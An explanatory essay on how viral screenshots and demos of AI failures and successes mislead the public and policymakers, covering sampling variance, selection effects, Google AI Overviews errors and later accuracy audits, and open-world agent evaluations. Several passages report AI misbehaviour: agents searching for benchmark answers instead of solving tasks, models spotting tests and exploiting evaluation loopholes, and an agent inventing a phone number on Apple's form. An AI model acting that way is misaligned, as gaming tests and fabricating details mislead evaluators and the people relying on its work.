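# How viral examples of AI failure and success shape public and policy beliefs about what AI can do

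## Anecdotes, demonstrations and evaluations: what each one is

Viral examples of AI failure and success are single outputs of AI systems, usually shared as a screenshot, clip or news story, that spread widely and that people take as evidence of what the technology can do. Most of the systems involved are large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and produce an answer piece by piece. A chatbot lets people use such a model through a chat window. An agent gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through a task over many steps. Companies, universities and government institutes also test these systems formally, with many tasks and a scoring rule, but the results are tables and percentages, which spread less easily than a screenshot. It therefore matters for AI policy how much a single example can prove and how far it moves the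 public and lawmakers.

Three invented cases illustrate the range of examples. A user asks a chatbot how many times a letter occurs in a word, gets the wrong number and posts the screenshot. A software company announces that its agent finished a programming job over a weekend that takes an engineer a week. A researcher in a committee room types a request into a chatbot, and a dozen legislators watch it produce a plan for an attack on a water supply.

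Suppose all three examples are genuine. The screenshot shows that one model, asked in one way, gave one wrong answer. It doesn't show how often the model gets the count wrong or whether a newer version would get it right. The company's announcement shows that the agent can do the job, though perhaps only on the sixth try and with an engineer standing by. The legislators learn that the chatbot can print text that looks like a plan. Judging whether the plan would work takes someone who knows water systems, and nobody in the room has checked whether the same text could already be found with a web search.

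### One output is one draw

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software around it picks one. *LLMbench* (2026) explains that when a setting called temperature is above zero, the model samples from these probabilities and does not always take the most likely token. A different word early in an answer changes the probabilities of everything after it, so two answers to the same question can turn out quite different. *Beyond One Output* (2026) notes that language models "produce a distribution of responses rather than just one", and a screenshot records only one of those responses.

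A model's answers to the same prompt can still vary at temperature zero, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. One cause is that the provider's servers process many users' requests together in batches, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

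A model's single answers vary much more from run to run than its average score over many questions, because changes in individual answers mostly cancel out. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34% of output variance to variation within one model, enough to make noise look like a real difference in a test with one sample per prompt. In *Jais 3* (2026), developers ran each of their Arabic-centred models three times on every benchmark, changing only the random seed, and almost 90% of the scores moved by less than one point. The least stable scores tended to come from small benchmarks, such as one with 100 questions, where the standard deviation between runs reached 4.2 points.

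An average over repeated attempts estimates the success rate, which is the share of attempts at a task that a model completes under stated conditions. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which Princeton researchers sent to the US standards agency, uses the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. If its attempts are independent, that agent has a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.3⁵) of succeeding at least once in five tries and about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of succeeding in all five. An onlooker who sees the best of five tries will therefore form a very different opinion of the agent from a customer who needs all five to work, even though both have accurate information.

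Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. They score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 70% of the time scores only 0.16.

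A reported example's denominator is the number of attempts it was drawn from. Without that number, an example is hard to interpret, whether it shows a success or a failure. An agent that completes a task 10% of the time has an 88% chance of completing it at least once in twenty tries, so a company that keeps trying can usually get a success to report. A chatbot that miscounts letters once in ten thousand times will still give about a hundred wrong answers if a million people ask.

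Chance is only part of the variation. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, write the score a model gets on question *i* as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's underlying capability on that question, s is the effect of the question's wording, r is the effect of settings such as temperature, g is the effect of context (for example, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot), and ε is random error. Repeating the question averages out only ε. If a question is awkwardly worded, asking it twenty times does not remove the effect of the wording. Formal tests have this problem too, since most benchmarks contain only one phrasing of each question.

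The wording of a prompt can have a large effect on the result. Rabanser and colleagues found that many agents handled broken tools well but performed worse when the same instruction was reworded. Results also depend on the model version and on the company that hosts it, because hosts may run the same model at reduced precision or with a lower limit on how much text it can process at once.

On long tasks, the number of tokens an agent can use may matter most. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested agents with increasing token budgets. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens per task, had an 80% chance of success on hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same chance on tasks that take about four hours. No model completed a simulated network attack that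 would take an expert roughly 20 hours until the budget reached at least 30 million tokens. Benchmarks typically allow far fewer tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its own budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt as 10 to 1,000 times the usual default. Extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. On a benchmark of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its normal budget.

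### Four claims that a single example can seem to support

People who argue over a viral example often confuse four claims that each need different evidence: that the model can do what the example shows, that it usually does it, that it does it in ordinary use, and that this causes harm.

The claim that a system can do something needs the least evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". One genuine success under known conditions is enough to show that a system can do a task in those conditions, provided that luck is an unlikely explanation. Jo and Wilson borrow two terms from educational testing, "guess" for a right answer without the skill and "slip" for a wrong answer despite having it. A single correct reply to a yes-or-no question may well be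 a guess, but nobody produces a week's worth of working code by guessing. Failures are weaker evidence about what a system can do, because a slip, a bad prompt or a small budget can each cause one. A miscounted letter is therefore far from proof that a model cannot count.

A claim that an AI system usually succeeds at a task needs a success rate to support it, and how high that rate must be depends on who checks the work. The Princeton comment notes that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose user reviews every result but far too low for an agent that acts alone. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) defends the use of very small samples but acknowledges that when the underlying success rate is low, one success may show that a task is feasible while providing little evidence about a typical attempt.

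"In ordinary use" refers to what happens when people ask their own questions of the product as sold. The chatbot in the committee room may have been jailbroken, meaning that somebody had bypassed or removed its refusals of harmful requests. Jailbreaking wouldn't weaken the claim that the model can write the plan, but it would make the scene a poor guide to what a member of the public would get by asking. Evaluators distinguish capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from propensity evaluations, which test how likely it is to behave in some way. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

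Showing harm requires the most evidence, and most of that evidence lies outside the model. Someone has to act on the output, the action has to work, and the person must have lacked an equally good source. Bengio and colleagues call the relevant quantity marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Evaluators use the term uplift for how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they had before, such as web search. But a harm can be serious even if it is rare. An agent that deletes a customer's database once in a thousand jobs has an excellent success rate, yet a single verified deletion is serious evidence about its safety. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes.

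### What each kind of evidence records

An anecdote is a report of one or a few AI outputs that somebody picked because they are striking, with no count of the attempts behind them. The letter-counting screenshot and the company's announcement are both anecdotes. A demonstration is a staged showing, live or recorded, of an AI system doing something for an audience. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored automatically, used to compare models. A systematic evaluation is a test whose designers fix the tasks, the scoring and the number of attempts in advance and report the results in full. An example can move from one category to another, as when a clip from a demonstration circulates without its details and becomes an anecdote.

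| | Attempts | Conditions | Scoring | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdote | No count | Often just the product's name | The judgement of whoever posts it | None |
| Demonstration | The presenter knows of any rehearsals; the audience may not | The presenter's choice, sometimes disclosed | The audience's impression | Seldom any |
| Benchmark | Fixed set of tasks, often one run of each | Standard prompts; published accounts often omit settings | Answer key or automatic grader | Other models, sometimes people |
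| Systematic evaluation | Fixed in advance, all reported | Model version, host, prompts, tools, budget, safeguards | Rule fixed in advance | Depends on the question: another model, experts, people without AI |

Usage in the field is looser than this. The International Network's guidance applies "evaluation" to any set of tasks given to a model, and many published tests fall short of the stricter sense. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reviewed 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models. Of the papers that could be read in full, only 18.4% gave the date of the test. Among full papers on reasoning models, which can work through intermediate steps before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether that feature was on or off. The median paper tested models that trailed the best publicly available ones at the time, yet *Frontier Lag* estimates that about half of the abstracts drew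 conclusions about "AI" as a category. Such a paper has a denominator but still invites much the same mistake as the screenshot. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, a larger budget and repeated tries. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists further techniques, such as having several copies of a model criticise one another, and cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. There is no agreed standard for how much effort is enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the effort a motivated bad actor would make, and acknowledges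 that some further improvement is always possible. Too much tuning on the test questions themselves inflates the score, so the International Network tells evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on another.

Viral failures and viral successes usually sit at opposite ends of this scale. The user who posted the miscounted letter typed one line into a chat window, while the company with the weekend agent may have spent months on its prompts and tools. Someone who concludes from these two examples that AI is erratic is partly comparing a casual question with an engineering project.

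### Three positions

Some researchers argue that nobody should judge AI by single examples, because a striking output is compatible with almost any success rate when the number of attempts is unknown. Others, including Kapoor and colleagues, defend open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an AI agent one long real-world task, document the run carefully and read the agent's logs closely. They argue that this can reveal capabilities that benchmarks miss and deserves weight despite the sample of one. Advocates of live demonstrations think lawmakers should watch AI systems do dangerous things, because they will grasp a risk sooner by seeing it than by reading about it in a table.

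Much of the disagreement is over facts, such as how often the outputs that spread are typical of the systems that produced them, and how much capability formal tests miss. UK AISI's budget results suggest that the tests can miss a lot in hacking and software engineering. It also matters whether seeing one failure or success makes people better or worse at predicting what the same system will do next. In the committee-room case, the relevant facts include whether politicians give a vivid example more weight than data, and whether their response fits the actual risk. Someone could accept that one well-documented run proves a capability and still not want it shown at a hearing, if watching it made legislators less accurate about everything else the system does.

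## The case against judging AI by single examples

Screenshots and clips can mislead even when they are real. People post results that are funny, alarming or impressive, and readers don't know how many attempts those were chosen from. When a product has many users, this selection means that a single failure reveals almost nothing about how often the product fails.

### The selection effect in numbers

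Suppose a model fails at some kind of question with probability p, and K people each ask it one such question. If the attempts are independent, the chance that nobody gets a failure is (1 − p)^K, so the chance that at least one person has a failure to post is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If 50,000 people each try a model once, and it fails once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one of them gets a failure is 99.3%. For a worse model that fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is almost 100%. A reader who sees a failed answer therefore learns almost nothing about which of the two models produced it. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, is about 1.007. Someone who initially gave each model a 50% chance of being the source should raise that to 50.2% for the worse one.

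If the same reader had picked one attempt in advance and watched it fail, the ratio would be 10 (0.001 divided by 0.0001), and 50% should rise to 91%. The failed answer could be identical in both cases.

| People who try | Chance of a failure to post if the model fails 1 in 10,000 times | Chance if it fails 1 in 1,000 times | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 9.6 |
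| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | nearly 100% | 1.6 |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | nearly 100% | 1.007 |

A single failure is decent evidence of how often a tool fails if a hundred people have tried it, but almost useless if fifty thousand have. Readers seldom know how many people have used the tool, because those who post failures rarely include that number.

If people posted every failure, the number of screenshots would help tell the models apart, since the better one would produce about 5 and the worse one about 50. In practice, a few favourites circulate and thousands of people may type the same question into the same product, which adds posts but no information about how it handles other questions. A complete absence of failure posts would also be evidence for the better model, which has a 0.7% chance of getting through 50,000 attempts without a failure, while the worse one has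 practically none. But a product with millions of users will rarely go without a posted failure. The same arithmetic applies to impressive successes, with p as the chance of getting one.

### What a screenshot leaves out

A screenshot doesn't show how hard somebody worked to get it. Many of the best-known examples come from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google places above its search results, and some involve questions that hardly anyone would ask in earnest. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes its reporters' search for the meaning of "milk the thunder", which is not an English idiom. The Overview they got cited a page about two other expressions, one about stealing thunder and one about spilt milk. The mistake was real, but the question had a false premise, and a product's error rate on such questions is weak evidence of its error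 rate on sincere ones.

People can also steer the system's answers through its sources. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times article in the Miami Herald, describes how the BBC podcast host Thomas Germain published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in which he ranked himself first. A day later he searched for the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists, and Google listed him first. A screenshot of that answer alone would not show that he had written its source.

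Cropping can change the meaning of a real output. *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (The New York Times, 2024) describes an AI Overview that told users in bold type to clean a washing machine with "chlorine bleach and white vinegar", which together can give off harmful chlorine gas. Smaller type below told them to use one and then the other. The full answer was careless and confusing, but a picture of the bold line alone would look like an instruction to make poison gas. A cropped chatbot conversation can also leave out the user's earlier request for a silly answer.

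Hidden human help usually makes an AI system look more capable than it is. A clip of an agent finishing a job rarely shows who chose the task, who restarted the agent after a crash or who corrected it halfway through. People can also step in after a failure. Tom's Hardware's *17 cringe-worthy Google AI answers demonstrate the problem with training* reported in May 2024 that Google was manually blocking the most controversial queries, although Google said it doesn't simply fix queries one by one. Anyone who reran a famous query a week later was testing those repairs as well as the model.

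Examples also go out of date, and a screenshot seldom names the model version. Staged successes go out of date as quickly as embarrassing failures. When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, introduced AI Overviews, he and his colleagues suggested six queries for the public to try. Within weeks, The New York Times ran all six and found that only one still produced an Overview (*Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws*, 2024).

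Finally, an example can be fabricated. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser and take a screenshot that looks exactly like a real one.

### Google's AI Overviews in May 2024

Google launched AI Overviews for everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024. The feature uses a version of Google's Gemini language model and the company's search rankings to write answers with links to web pages. Within days, users were posting its mistakes. One Overview recommended mixing nontoxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, which it seems to have taken from an 11-year-old joke on the forum site Reddit. Another advised eating at least one rock a day, based on an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion. The newsletter Indicator noted that Overviews had also misidentified poisonous mushrooms and given wrong advice on treating a rattlesnake bite.

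There is good evidence that many of these errors were real. Google confirmed to CNN that it had removed two Overviews, one stating that Barack Obama is a Muslim and the other that no African country's name begins with K. The Tom's Hardware reporter captured 17 bad answers between 15 and 25 May, some from original queries and some by repeating queries other people had posted. Google later explained where the glue and rock answers came from and did not dispute either.

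Fake examples spread alongside genuine ones. On 23 May a user of X posted a picture of a Google AI Overview saying that it is always safe to leave a dog in a hot car. The post received more than 51,000 likes in a day, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet jokes. The technology site Neowin presented the fake as a factual error next to the genuine glue answer. Google said that no such Overview had ever appeared.

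The New York Times at first reported a darker fake as a real result, then published a correction on 24 May. The fake seemed to show Google suggesting a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression. Four days after the correction, The New Daily (2024), an Australian news site, still listed the bridge answer among the advice users had received. Quartz described the answer as a real Overview in the same article that reported Google's statement about faked screenshots. NBC News' *Glue on pizza?* acknowledged that readers could hardly tell real answers from fake ones on social media, or judge how often the false answers occurred.

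The evidence that these particular pictures were fakes comes mainly from Google, the company they embarrassed. Google encouraged people to run the searches themselves, but a failed repeat couldn't prove that a picture was fake, because answers vary from one search to the next and Google was changing the product at the time. The Indicator writer got genuine results from a set of searches on 23 May but could not reproduce all of them when the newsletter went out a few days later. Without a record from the time of the search, an outsider can't distinguish a forged answer from one that Google has since removed.

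### What "one in every 7 million" counted

Google's main reply was *AI Overviews*, a 30 May blog post by its head of search, Liz Reid. Reid wrote that there had been a very large number of faked screenshots but that some odd and inaccurate Overviews "certainly did show up". She explained that practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots went viral, and that almost no serious web page discusses the question. The system linked to The Onion's article because a geological software company had republished it on its website. Google had since made more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries and less use of satire and forum posts.

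Reid also said that fewer than one in 7 million "unique queries" that produced an Overview had led to a content policy violation that Google knew of. This was a better answer than another screenshot because it had a denominator, but it didn't address the criticism. Critics were complaining about wrong answers, and the rate counted policy violations, which Reid described as Overviews with information that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise in breach of the rules. An Overview that gives the wrong year for a battle would not normally break any policy. Even that boundary is unclear, since Google told CNN that the answer about African countries did violate its policies.

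The denominator, "unique queries", suggests that Google counted each distinct query once, however many people typed it, so the figure may not show how many users saw a violation. It also covers only the violations that Google found, and Google's post doesn't explain how it looked for them. A rate can mislead as badly as a screenshot when people apply it to the wrong event. *Google Explains Improvements To its AI Overviews*, a blog post by the marketing agency uSERP, told readers that inaccurate answers, rather than violations, had affected fewer than one in 7 million searches.

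On accuracy, Reid wrote only that Google's tests put AI Overviews "on par" with featured snippets, an older feature that displays a passage extracted from a web page. She gave no percentage for either. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) later compared the two features using 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other 33% of the time. If every inconsistency meant that at least one was wrong, and the two were equally accurate, each would be wrong on at least 16% of the pages where both appeared. Some inconsistencies may not involve an error, and parents' questions are not typical of all searches. Still, Google's comparison offers little reassurance without a figure for the snippets' accuracy.

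### Later measurements

Independent figures for the accuracy of AI Overviews became available in 2026. At the request of The New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi ran queries from SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult factual questions with known answers, through Google Search. The Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

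The Miami Herald reported that each round covered 4,326 searches, but the second figure comes from a smaller sample. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, bases the Gemini 3 results on the 1,609 queries for which Oumi could retrieve both the Overview and the exact passages it cited. Of these Overviews, 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. When Oumi compared the two Gemini versions on the same 158 queries, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, a difference of about eight questions. Another AI model, GPT-5, judged whether each answer was correct, and Oumi's staff checked a small sample by hand.

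Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching". Webb reasonably answers the first objection by noting that Gemini models score within about three points of their SimpleQA result on a version Google has corrected. The second objection is stronger, because SimpleQA consists of hard questions and a 9% error rate on them does not measure the error rate for ordinary searches.

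The most widely quoted number from this work doesn't account for that difference. The newspaper article multiplied the error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year and arrived at tens of millions of wrong answers an hour (5 trillion a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million). But as *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) points out, not every search produces an Overview. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries that spring and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. If that share held for all searches, the total would drop to about 7 million an hour, and it would still be based on the error rate for hard questions. The true number may well be in the millions, but it can't be calculated from these studies.

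Xu and colleagues also split the Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and compared each with the pages it cited. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% didn't appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. These figures measure whether the cited pages support the claims, not whether the claims are true, since a claim can be correct even if the cited page doesn't mention it.

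The most recent audit covers health, where a wrong answer can do more harm. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote a marking scheme for each question. They collected the results over three days in September 2026 and used an AI model, GPT-4.1, to apply the schemes. For 2,065 of the AI Overviews, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those Overviews made at least one such claim. One example was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. On questions that called for an emergency referral, 94.9% of the 413 Overviews directed the user to care with appropriate urgency, and about 21 did not. The 22.2% figure applies to questions where physicians expected a particular mistake,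 so it is not an error rate for health searches in general. The questions were also longer than typical Google queries.

None of these studies measured AI Overviews as they were in May 2024, and no later study can. But they show that people who read "one in 7 million" as an error rate were wrong by several orders of magnitude, at least for hard factual questions and health. People who concluded from the glue answer that AI Overviews make a lot of mistakes were closer to the truth, though a single answer was not good evidence for that conclusion. The errors the studies found are also mostly too dull to share. In one of Oumi's examples, an Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986.

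### Sarkar on "stupid AI answers"

Some researchers would drop the viral examples altogether. In *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, an essay from the University of Cambridge, Sarkar (2025) argues that people who ask Google how many rocks to eat already know the answer. They have heard about the funny reply and want to see it for themselves, laugh and pass it on, so a sensible reply would disappoint them. Sarkar therefore calls the rock answer "superficially" incorrect but "discursively" correct, because it gives users what they wanted. Once enough people run a query for this reason, observers can assume that anyone who types it is joining in a joke. The joke depends on imagining a naive user who would believe the answer, although nobody taking part is that user.

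Sarkar doesn't mind the public and the press enjoying these screenshots, but says researchers should stop presenting such answers as examples of incorrect AI behaviour in papers, talks and even academic conversation. The essay mentions a workshop presentation, ostensibly about responsible AI, that was little more than a series of the screenshots with commentary. Such examples leave less room for real harms and make the real harms presented beside them look frivolous. They also give the impression that people find failures through mischief, when researchers have rigorous methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

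The argument works well for the rock query, which Google said practically nobody had asked before. It is less convincing as a reason to deny that the answer was a failure. A system that repeats satire as fact when someone is joking may do the same when someone is serious, and Google looked for patterns in the viral examples and changed the product. Sarkar accepts that subtler mistakes can mislead people who lack the background to spot them, but leaves those cases for later work. The essay is a humanistic argument about examples from 2024 and has no data on who typed the queries. Sarkar also suggests, as a charitable expectation, that most people can tell a viral moment from the real state of the technology, but does not test this factual claim.

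Researchers can avoid relying on single examples without building a benchmark. The Indicator writer first chose a user and a topic, a teenage boy looking up "mewing" (a tongue posture that supposedly sharpens the jawline), then ran several queries such a boy might type and showed the results to a physician. One AI Overview recommended 20 to 30 minutes of mewing a day, while others mentioned the lack of scientific support. A handful of searches can't establish an error rate, but choosing the topic in advance avoids much of the bias that comes from collecting only striking mistakes. The main weakness the test exposed was that Overviews set enthusiasts' claims beside experts' doubts without weighing them, a flaw that would never have gone viral.

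### When a rare error still matters

The usual reply is that rare errors still matter in a product with an enormous audience. The blog post *Why Google Search AI Overviews Are a “Misinformation Machine”* (2026) argues that even small percentages at Google's scale "represent vast numbers of actual human beings". This is correct, and it means a low error rate is not enough to dismiss a complaint. But a large audience also makes the error rate more important. If people ask 10 million questions a day, the two models in the calculation above would give 1,000 and 10,000 wrong answers. The size of the harm depends on which model is in use, and a screenshot can't show that.

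A single example is more useful for showing that a model sometimes makes an error than for showing how often. One genuine screenshot of a model recommending a lethal dose of a drug disproves the claim that it never does so. If the error is serious enough, that may be all anyone needs to know, because a company ought to fix a fault that could kill someone whether it occurs once in 1,000 attempts or once in 10,000.

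Forgery matters most when a single example is used to show that a model sometimes makes a mistake rather than never. Suppose a convincing fake would appear with probability f even if the model never made the mistake. Then a screenshot favours "sometimes" over "never" by a likelihood ratio of at most 1/f. If f is 1%, the ratio can reach 100. In late May 2024, when users were competing to post the most outlandish answer, f was probably close to 1 for anything shocking enough, so an unverified screenshot of a deadly answer was very weak evidence, while a verified report of the same answer would have been strong evidence.

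An absurd or coached example can also involve a serious risk. Germain invented the hot-dog championship as a joke, but criminals have used the same weakness. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud via Fake Contact* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that scammers got Google's and OpenAI's systems to display false customer service numbers, and people who trusted them lost money. Another entry, OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), describes misleading advice for patients with cancer and liver disease.

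Formal tests are also poor at finding very rare errors. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure (roughly 3/p, where p is the failure rate). For one in a million, the number is about 3 million. Oumi's and Agnoli's samples were far smaller. Users of a popular product make that many attempts in ordinary use, so they are very good at discovering that a fault exists, even though the same large K makes a screenshot useless for estimating its rate. Reid conceded that even after extensive testing "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature".

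AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* describes an error that probably no benchmark included. People who searched for the non-emergency police line in Salem, Oregon, got the private phone number of the husband of Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, and he began receiving voicemails about erratic drivers. This single wrong answer doesn't show how often such errors happen, but the people searching really wanted the police line, and the voicemails were evidence that didn't depend on a screenshot.

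## The case for taking a single well-documented result seriously

A single result can be much stronger evidence than a screenshot if researchers choose the task beforehand, record everything the AI system does and let other people inspect the record. This is the idea behind the open-world evaluations that Kapoor and colleagues defend.

Kapoor and colleagues keep their definition loose on purpose. Typically, the agent deals with live users or services, the task would take a person days or weeks, and people may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test. A test can lack one of these features and still qualify. For example, they include a 2025 livestream in which Anthropic's model Claude played a Pokémon game in a closed environment and got stuck in one place for about 80 hours.

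### What benchmarks get wrong

Benchmarks can make AI look more capable than it is. To score a task automatically, designers must specify exactly what counts as success, and developers can then train models on similar tasks. Harbor, a leading platform for testing agents, is also used to train them. Test questions also leak into training data, either directly or as close paraphrases. Scores then rise whether or not the model has gained the underlying skill. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, a model that always guesses does better on multiple-choice medical questions but gives doctors worse support.

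Agents also find shortcuts during the test itself. Narayanan (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describes 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Some logs record agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Even solutions found without shortcuts may not be good enough for real use. Kapoor and colleagues cite research showing that many solutions pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, but would not satisfy the software's maintainers.

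Benchmarks can also make AI look less capable than it is. An agent that could complete a purchase may fail because the website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots. Evaluators who run hundreds of tasks can't step in each time or spend much on each one. Narayanan's runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each. UK AISI's experiments suggest that small token budgets can substantially understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

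Even an accurate average can be the wrong thing to measure. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports on a new benchmark of 100 everyday tasks involving cluttered collections of emails, spreadsheets and receipts. On average, even agents with leading models failed to fully complete four tasks in ten. A business that wants to hand its invoices to an agent needs to know that average, but an app store preparing for automated spam needs to know what an agent can do with a good setup and plenty of money. Kapoor and colleagues call this the upper bound of capability, and it matters to the app store because they expect that what is possible only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread. Finding that upper bound requires best-case runs.

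Many evaluators also read the logs of benchmark runs. But when they find a flaw in the benchmark, they have to release a new version, which can take months, and rerun the older models to keep the scores comparable. With a single long task, researchers can find most of the faults in rehearsal and deal with others as they come up. Kapoor and colleagues want both kinds of test, and don't claim that theirs is generally more informative.

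### An app in the App Store

In their own first experiment, the researchers tested whether an agent could build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks already test whether agents can write code, so the researchers asked for a simple app and focused on the other steps needed to publish it. A developer has to set up signing certificates, prepare screenshots and descriptions, publish a privacy policy on a web page, fill in compliance questionnaires and deal with Apple's reviewers.

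The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a popular scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working). It had a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, Gmail and the code-hosting site GitHub. The team told the agent that it was being evaluated and that they would count avoidable requests for help, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. The main criterion for success was whether the app ended up in the store.

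Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50. The team did two dry runs, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, and then started the full run. In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

People stepped in five times, and the researchers don't count four of those against the agent. Apple blocks automated clicks on sensitive windows such as two-factor authentication, someone had to log in to the developer account, the team had to approve the release, and OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart. The fifth intervention was avoidable, because the agent asked for help finding login details that the team had already given it. A team member suggested reusing the old details, and the agent then found a stored access key and carried on without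 logging in.

The logs also contained an error that the team noticed only later. The agent had asked for help with the login details, but it made up the phone number on Apple's form, using one reserved for fictional use. Apple approved the app anyway. The researchers think their own instructions may have encouraged the agent to invent the number, since they had told it that avoidable requests would count against it. The finished app works, but its sound switch does nothing and its screenshot in the store has visible formatting errors.

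The run cost about $1,000, but development and submission accounted for only $25 of that. Nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied, which the agent did every five minutes because the team had shortened OpenClaw's default thirty-minute interval. Partway through, the agent started, unprompted, to delegate the checks to subagents and keep shorter memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

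The researchers worried that spammers might soon submit apps by the thousand. The $25 is the important figure for that risk, because a spammer could check for replies far less often and would pay for the setup only once. The researchers told Apple's product security team about the result four weeks before publishing it. The warning was sensible, but one approved app doesn't show that Apple would let through a thousand similar ones. Apple's reviewers also raised no serious objections, so the run didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection.

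### A compiler for $20,000

Agents may need much more human preparation for a harder task. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 Claude agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access. Their compiler, about 100,000 lines long, could build a working version of the operating system Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard test suites.

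The agents wrote the code, while most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and feedback that guided them. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini added automatic checks to catch this. Linux caused a more serious problem, because all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved it with a tool that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the new one, so that each agent could look for bugs in different files. A project without a finished compiler to compare against might have stalled here.

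Carlini also lists what the compiler can't do. It relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even when its optimisations are on and GCC's are off. Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these limitations but didn't fully succeed.

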